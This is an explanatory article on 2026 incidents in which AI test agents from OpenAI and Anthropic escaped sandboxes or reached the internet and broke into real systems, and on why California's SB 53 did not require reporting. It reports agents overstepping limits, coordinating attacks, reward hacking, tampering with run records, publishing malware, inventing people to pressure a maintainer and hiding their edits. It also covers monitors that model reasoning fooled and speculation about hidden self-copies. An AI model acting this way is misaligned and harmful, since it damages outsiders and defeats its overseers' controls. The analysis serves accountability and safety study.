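The limits that agents did observe were sometimes odd. One agent found that it could send email from the hacked application on Modal, and it proposed to the board that it email a dataset's owner to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped it. In its reasoning, the first agent named the objector as 38148C, apparently the same agent that found the way into Hugging Face's servers.

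None of the agents warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the right ones to tell. The search relied on an AI model that may have missed cases, but if warnings had been common, someone at OpenAI would presumably have received one.

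The agents were much more forthcoming with each other. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs. One message asked an agent to confirm that it accepted "permadeath". Another agent hesitated to give up its large remaining budget, but others persuaded it, and it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

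The investigators call this altruism, but many of the volunteers thought they were already "poisoned" and so had little chance of passing anyway. The investigators reviewed 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack, and only 21 of those agents mentioned helping others or the group. The wish to help did influence agents' behavior, but the test score was a much more common reason for attacking Hugging Face.

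### Is "rogue" the right word?

The argument over the word "rogue" began in July, before anyone outside the investigation knew about the imaginary check. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said "It's not gone rogue" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In his view, the model had cheated to do what OpenAI had asked.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than that the model had developed malicious goals. He also disagreed that the model had just followed orders, because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

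The later evidence supports Hobbhahn on this point. OpenAI had told the agents which flaw to use, and many of them recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. If an employee did the same, saying that the boss had asked for results would be a weak excuse.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, objects to "rogue" for a different reason. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls the word a "convenient framing" for OpenAI. She argues that the company neglected basic engineering, and that the word lets it avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful and unstoppable.

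She is right that the word can distract from OpenAI's choices, but her claim that the models have no autonomy or intent is harder to defend. Whether or not machines can have intent, no person chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations.

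"Rogue" is therefore a fair description of what the agents did, but it is misleading about why they did it. Many readers will take it to mean that the agents had turned against their makers, when they were still trying to pass their makers' test. "Loss-of-control incident", the term in Newsom's order, is more accurate because it covers both the agents exceeding their limits and OpenAI failing to stop them, without implying a rebellion.

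### A warning shot, or an accident waiting to happen?

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm but shows people that much worse could follow. OpenAI calls the hack a warning shot mainly to make the point that, without proper safeguards, AI agents are now capable of getting around technical controls and taking dangerous actions that no human directed.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, went much further in a personal post. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far AI behaviour has moved, not estimating the probability of a takeover.

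Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her argument that the agents worked in larger numbers than in earlier cases, cooperated more, pursued more ambitious goals over a longer time and were more deceptive. She thinks another combined jump of that size could lead agents to try to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this within about six months, or by roughly the end of February 2027. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI.

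The opposing view is that the agents were cheating on a badly contained test. Many failures support this view, including the sandboxes' indirect route to the internet and the lack of monitoring during these tests. Agents could set up the first message board without hacking anything, because they shared a login. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

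Outside specialists had similar complaints about the setup. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, another security company, told The Stack that giving sandboxed agents access to a caching proxy, a go-between that fetches and stores files, was "entirely unnecessary". Even Shea-Blymyer, who had been struck by the agents' autonomy, said "the front door was left open" on some of the other accounts they used, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

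OpenAI replies that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. That is true of the July escape, but the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws, so it should have planned for them to find some in the sandbox.

The best evidence for this reading came afterwards, when OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. If the setup makes that much difference, the behaviour can't be an unshakeable drive.

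But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent, 38148c, found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. This estimate is rough, because agents encouraged each other and a smaller group might have given up. OpenAI also describes the result as preliminary.

Weak security explains how the agents got out, how they got so far and why OpenAI took so long to notice. The cheating motive explains why they chose Hugging Face, and why their interest fell once they found nothing there about the scorer. It also fits the lack of any reports that they demanded money or sabotaged the site's public models.

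Neither explanation accounts for why so many agents kept going when they knew they shouldn't, or why none of them told a human. The training evidence is more useful here. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training on tasks teaches a model to pursue success in the task at hand, to repeat actions that worked before, and to gain abilities that are useful in general. This would help explain why agents collected credentials and tools with no particular use in mind.

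*OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, which Küsters wrote before the revised motive came out, is more reassuring. It also describes the hack as textbook reward hacking, but places the danger in the freedom OpenAI had given the model rather than in the model itself. This is useful for deciding what to fix first, but too simple as an explanation, because OpenAI's evidence suggests that training had made the model more inclined to misuse whatever freedom it had.

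OpenAI's technical report describes the hack as an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That description is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. The same combination had already occurred in May, during training, when the agents had a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, took part in the July attack, and the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July ran on a third model.

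There may have been other cases. Reuters reported in July that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish a link to the hack, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

Cotra therefore has good reason to treat the hack as more than a lapse in security. The next step in her argument is weaker because it depends on agents wanting to keep running in secret, and there is little sign of that in the July transcripts. The agents mostly hid things from automated checks, not from people, and some volunteered to end their own runs. Loyalty to a group may be just as worrying as self-preservation, since a group can outlast any of its members, but this group was organised around a test and lost momentum when most of its members stopped running.

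People outside OpenAI also know little about the days after 13 July, when agents became administrators of one of the company's research clusters. The writer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents set up hidden copies of themselves then, though he doubted they had. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew about and began fully rebuilding the cluster.

A third view, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), accepts the alarm but not the forecast. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that complex systems will produce some accidents however well people run them. It compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of hand and unintentionally disabled about a tenth of the computers then on the internet. The shock led to the first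 organised teams for responding to computer emergencies. The paper argues that an accident investigators can study is valuable, and that the right response is to build similar teams for AI rather than ban risky experiments.

The comparison with Morris's program is useful for thinking about the response, but less useful for understanding the cause. His program spread too fast because he had made a mistake in the code. OpenAI's agents considered whether to attack Hugging Face, and many attacked knowing that it was outside their task. Better emergency teams would limit the damage from such a choice but wouldn't make it less likely.

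Whether other companies' models would make the same choice matters more than whether to call it "rogue". According to Platformer, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found that every model in a recent study of hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote that no lab had a robust solution. He thought companies should "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us", however serious their own incidents had been.

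## What happened in the incidents involving Anthropic's agents?

In four incidents in 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September. Each agent worked alone, and far fewer agents were involved than in the Hugging Face hack. But Anthropic took much longer to notice, about three months for attacks in April and seven months for one in January.

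Anthropic's agents went online through a connection that had been open all along. News reports, including ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) and the article by Kuang that Lost Coast Outpost reprinted, described the agents as escaping from their tests, which isn't quite accurate.

Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, mainly from *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) and the much longer *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is separate from that investigation and is based only on a document that Anthropic wrote in August.

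Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes people using Claude to break into computers. Those are a different kind of event because a person decides to attack and uses the AI as a tool.

### The test set-up

An outside firm, Irregular, built all the tests involved. They were "capture-the-flag" exercises, similar to ExploitGym but with a fictional target to break into.

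Anthropic told each agent that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic also didn't tell the agents which systems they were allowed to attack. Like OpenAI, it had turned off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products.

### Four break-ins

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut itself off from its target, which made the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's set-up blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to finish, took over a third party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It stopped when it ran out of budget.

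Anthropic dated the earliest of its first three incidents to April. That was probably the one involving Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. The task was to find the name of a user of a made-up company's chat application, but a real company had nearly the same name. In four runs, agents that were stuck came across the real company online and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it attacked the real company, downloading user records and chat histories and deleting a user's account.

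All four of these agents recognised that the company was real and carried on. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the run and asked the model whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had authorised it, the model always acknowledged that it had no authorisation.

According to a letter from a member of Congress, an incident in June involved an internal research model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. The agent's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the agent had finished. While looking for the machine, the agent reached the internet, ran a long series of checks and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's system and downloaded files. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

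Anthropic is most concerned about a run by Claude Mythos 5. It gives no exact date for the run. The agent's task was to hack a fictional company, and it decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python packages. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money to pay for a phone number. It eventually found a free email service that worked.

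Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company and leaked credentials, which the agent used to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware, which would have limited the damage, but anyone could have installed the package.

Early in the run, the agent reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

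### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had identified itself on 21 July as the source of the Hugging Face hack. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It identified three incidents the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the incidents.

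The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, Anthropic conceded that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from the others afterwards.

Congressman Greg Casar (2026), whose letter dates one incident to June, told Anthropic on 2 September that nothing suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He has a point, since the April attacks went unnoticed until a rival's accident prompted a search. Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July. Anthropic had already said that neither company knew about the open connection, but their staff could still have seen warning signs without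 understanding them, as OpenAI's staff had.

He also asked whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. They weren't. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic had found a batch that its first search had missed, and the January incident was in it. Its 31 August post still mentioned only three incidents.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other case as serious. It relied on Claude to read the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged. This search was much more thorough than the first, but it could also have missed something.

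### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up, describing the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the agents had been misled about the internet and so took real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

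By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had put too much trust in what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now also blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the internet was real, and their recklessness in pursuing a task.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of the agent's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the agent had clearly said this of only 1% of the results.

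Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the agent committed to publishing the package, adding clues that the internet was real. With these clues, the model said its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. If the agent had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made more difference. The model did abandon its plan to publish on PyPI when Anthropic inserted a blunt statement that the system was on the public internet. These replays start in the middle of an attack, so they may overstate how readily the model would have begun one.

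The research model's good behaviour was also less reassuring than it first appeared. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when Anthropic offered it a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. The January agent had also been inclined to quit, so a working exit might have prevented two of the four incidents.

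Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but it now calls leaving out one set of tasks a mistake. The tasks, then in early versions, were meant to teach a model to respect limits, for instance by accepting failure when something legitimately blocks it. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic chose it. OpenAI had a similar incentive when it trained for persistence.

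### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August. It also paused its own tests briefly and its riskier training tasks for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in the same kind of training.

During the pause, Anthropic built a monitor that watches tests as they run. If an agent tries to break out or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to keep tests off the internet by default, to verify this before each test and to check that the task can be solved. Testers should now phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the set-up that may be false.

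Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because the agent's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too. When the agent's reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can therefore be misled by it, which is also a problem for OpenAI's plans to rely on such monitors.

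Newer models did better in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the newer models can clearly still behave this way.

### The UK incident

Mythos 5 was also the main model involved in an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) between 25 and 28 July. The institute was testing seven models on simulated networks and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

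In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm.

A faulty prompt led some agents to conclude wrongly that they could not solve the task within the rules, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The institute is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

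In the UK test, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. This weakens Anthropic's reassurance that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents the company investigated.

### Comparison with the Hugging Face hack

| | Hugging Face hack | Anthropic's four incidents | UK incident |
|---|---|---|---|
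| Agents | About 700 | Seven | One in each of 10 runs |
| Coordination | Shared message board and division of work | None found | Some agents reused accounts and material that another had left |
| Harm to others | Theft of private code, data and credentials; administrator-level access | Four break-ins; theft of user data; a deleted account; malware on a public site | None found |
| Time to detection | Hugging Face: about two days; OpenAI: nine days | About three months for April; seven for January | About three days |

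The Hugging Face hack was by far the largest, and it took more skill. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws to get out of their sandboxes, while Anthropic's had an open connection and mostly got into other systems with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. But the Claude agents' victims included people and companies that had nothing to do with AI testing, and at least one agent destroyed data.

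Three of Anthropic's four incidents began when an agent got stuck, having lost its target or failed to find the flag. OpenAI's agents similarly turned to the message board when they had impossible tasks. The exception was the Mythos 5 run, where the agent settled on its plan within its first 70 actions.

Anthropic's incidents also show that agents can attack outsiders without encouragement from other agents. Its agents worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours. Cooperation does help to explain how the Hugging Face hack grew so large.

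Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face hack, with a message board, to test the role of training. None of its released models attacked the simulated company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This result supports OpenAI's suspicion that its own training had contributed to the hack.

Newsom's order refers to hacks that went "undetected for months," which fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents that crashed a server and left traces all over Hugging Face's network, whereas a single agent in a contractor's test environment did little that would attract notice.

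## Why did California's AI safety law not cover the hack?

SB 53, the AI safety law that Newsom signed in 2025, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. But three of the four kinds of incident they must report involve death, injury or enormous damage, none of which the Hugging Face hack caused. The fourth involves models that deceive their developers, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the hack qualified.

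State officials decided that the hack fell below the reporting threshold, according to a September report by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack, and he is probably right. But lawmakers also caused the gap more directly by narrowing SB 53's list of reportable incidents shortly before it became law.

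### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and include OpenAI. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a large developer must:

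- publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that it uses only internally;
- publish a report with each new frontier model it releases, summarising its risk assessments and the part outside testers played in them;
- send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
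- report any critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

A developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

The law leaves companies to design most of their own safety practices. Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*. Companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and then checks what they say. Lawmakers can use that evidence to decide whether stricter rules are needed.

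OpenAI never planned to release Internal Model 1, which did most of the hacking, so the company had no release report to publish. The framework and the confidential summaries were the only routine paperwork that would have covered the model.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A risk must meet both parts of the law's definition to count as catastrophic. The first part requires a risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

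The second part requires that the model do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

News reports sometimes fail to distinguish the two parts. Lost Coast Outpost lists chemical or biological weapons as an alternative to the death and $1 billion thresholds, but under the statute a weapon counts only if the harm could reach one of those thresholds.

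The hack fits two of the three kinds of conduct, since the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and got outside OpenAI's control. Lawmakers had foreseen such events and mentioned AI-enabled hacking and loss of control in the law's opening findings. But they set a threshold for harm far above what the hack caused.

### The hack and the four kinds of critical safety incident

The first category in the law's list of critical safety incidents is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) that results in death or bodily injury. The agents took code, data and credentials from Hugging Face, and on 19 July they got far into OpenAI's research systems. Nobody was hurt, so this category wouldn't apply even if they had reached model weights there. The law's whistleblower chapter has a broader version that also counts property damage,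 but that version helps determine which employees the law protects, not what a company must report.

The next item on the list is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which requires more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Intangible property counts, so stolen code and data could contribute to the total, but nothing suggests losses on that scale. Hugging Face's chief executive requested $100 million of computing power from OpenAI, but this wasn't compensation, and even that amount is only a tenth of the threshold.

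The law also lists loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". It doesn't define loss of control, but the hack would fit most people's understanding of the term. Only the injury requirement rules it out. *The Frontier Act* (2026) is a draft congressional bill from Representative Trahan's office, dated the day after OpenAI identified itself as the source of the hack. Its list is nearly identical to California's, but it counts loss of control whether or not anyone is hurt. Under that wording, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the hack.

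The remaining type of reportable incident is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to undermine the developer's "controls or monitoring", even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at LawAI, concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the hack might meet some of these conditions, but that it was much less clear whether it met them all.

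They were unsure about deception because nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The reports of 26 August strengthened the case for deception, since agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs and one had planted a fake software image under a trusted name. But they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that amounts to subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The agents certainly defeated real controls, such as the limits on internet access, but mainly by exploiting software flaws and using stolen credentials, which isn't obviously deception.

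The law's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when a test is designed to bring out deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking of assigned programs. Arnold and Llerena also think the hack arguably falls outside the exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly when it says that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

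They consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The hack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. They accept that autonomous hacking skill makes an AI system potentially more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI.

A reasonable reply is that the condition concerns the risk an incident reveals, not the harm it does. Hundreds of agents had shown that they could carry out an unsupervised cyberattack and evade their developer's control. The law names both as routes to catastrophe. OpenAI later called the hack a warning shot.

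On the August evidence, OpenAI could have defended either reporting or not reporting. That is a weakness in a reporting rule, because a company that would rather not report can usually find a condition that is arguably unmet. Arnold and Llerena make the related objection that the state needs incident reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer or poses a greater risk, but under SB 53 the developer has to settle those questions before it owes the state a report. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way, so their laws have the same problem.

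### What the state and OpenAI said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the outside investigators published their main reports 16 days later, so much of the evidence of deception was not yet public when he spoke.

A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but it makes the hack sound like a break-in that any company might suffer, when an AI company's own models had broken into somebody else's systems.

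It isn't clear whether OpenAI told the state anything privately. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had informed law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account doesn't specify which ones. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. So OpenAI could have filed a voluntary report without the public knowing.

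Hugging Face could have filed a report too. Members of the public, as well as developers, can report critical safety incidents through Cal OES's online portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the others.

Even a mandatory report might not have added much. A developer only has to give the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI gave the public more than that on 21 July, the day after it found that its agents were connected to the hack and two weeks before a report would have been due.

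But the state can't count on every company to do the same. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the German incident before Reuters reported it in September.

Companies may also not be following the parts of SB 53 that clearly apply. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the accusation, which concerned new models rather than the hack.

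### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have given the state much more control. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that developers would have had to:

- take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or crime;
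- be able to shut down promptly the training and operation of every covered model under their control;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also made it clearer when a company would have to pay. If a violation led to injury, property damage or theft, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would always have been above $10 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

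Many technology companies and investors opposed the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it, according to The New Republic. The open-source group Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, according to Roll Call (2024). One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, told Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit". Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

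### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill on several grounds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, quotes his objections at length.

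He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill would also apply strict standards to even basic functions, whether or not a company was using a model in a high-risk setting. He feared it would hold back useful innovation, and wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

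Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office. He complained that the letter criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed the governor's objections while there was still time to change the bill.

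### How SB 53 became the compromise

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to recommend a different approach. Wiener based SB 53 on their working group's June 2025 report, which emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

His new bill was weaker than SB 1047 from the start and became weaker still. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required companies to disclose whether they could shut down their models in a critical incident, but not to have that ability. The final law doesn't include the disclosure requirement.

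In September 2025, lawmakers made the amendments most relevant to the hack. To address opponents' concerns, they dropped outside audits that would have been required from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

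A summary of SB 53 from Senator Wiener's office gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies would have to report. The final law covers these only if they cause injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model's conduct meets the conditions for deception. Without the September amendments, the hack would have been much more likely to qualify as a loss of control.

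Newsom's veto explains why Wiener had to settle for a narrower bill, but not why that bill excluded a loss of control in which nobody was hurt. Lawmakers could have kept the wider definition and left the rest of the law just as light, although Newsom might not have signed it. Wiener told KQED in July that he had worked hard with the governor to produce a bill Newsom would sign. He still described SB 53 as strong.

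### Would SB 1047 have covered the hack?

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have applied to the hack because the bill had several triggers. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but the bill's text mostly supports his claim.

SB 1047 listed four kinds of "artificial intelligence safety incident", and the hack fits two of them well. One was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit particular flaws in particular programs, but they attacked another company instead. The other was the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", which describes what happened to the sandboxes well. Neither kind of incident required injury, damage or deception.

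Under SB 1047, the incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". OpenAI could have argued that breaking into a company that hosts datasets does not make mass casualties or $500 million in damage more likely. The last condition in SB 53's deception category is similar, and the same answer applies. But this would have been OpenAI's main argument against reporting under SB 1047, whereas under SB 53 the company could also dispute whether there was any deception and whether the exception for evaluations applied.

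Happening during a test would not have exempted the hack either. SB 1047 waived some duties for models used only in training or "reasonable evaluation", including a risk assessment that developers had to make before using a model for anything else. But the duties to report incidents, protect the model against misuse and maintain a shutdown capability had no such exception.

### Was the veto a mistake?

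Newsom's objection that the vetoed bill covered only the largest models looks particularly weak after the hack, because models of that kind carried it out. He then signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its requirements only to companies with high revenue. Smaller models may still prove dangerous, but that is a reason to regulate them as well as the largest ones.

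His concern about how companies use their models also fits this case badly. Internal Model 1 was not on sale to hospitals, banks or anyone else. A law that applied only when a company used a model in a sensitive setting could easily have left it out.

The lack of evidence was a better argument against regulation in 2024 than it is now. Nobody had yet seen hundreds of agents break into another company, and a badly designed law can be hard to change. But companies have most of the evidence about their own models, so a governor who wants rules based on evidence has good reason to require incident reports early. Newsom could have objected to SB 1047's liability and audit rules and still asked for its reporting rule. The hack provides little evidence about his remaining concern, that regulation would harm innovation.

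A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. That seems plausible for audits, which the bill would have required from January 2026 and which California still does not require. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the hack, which would have depended largely on what the auditors examined.

Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom, said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thinks federal regulation would be better, but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

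Newsom's office answered the criticism by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It sets up no such review for the definition that mattered here, that of a critical safety incident.

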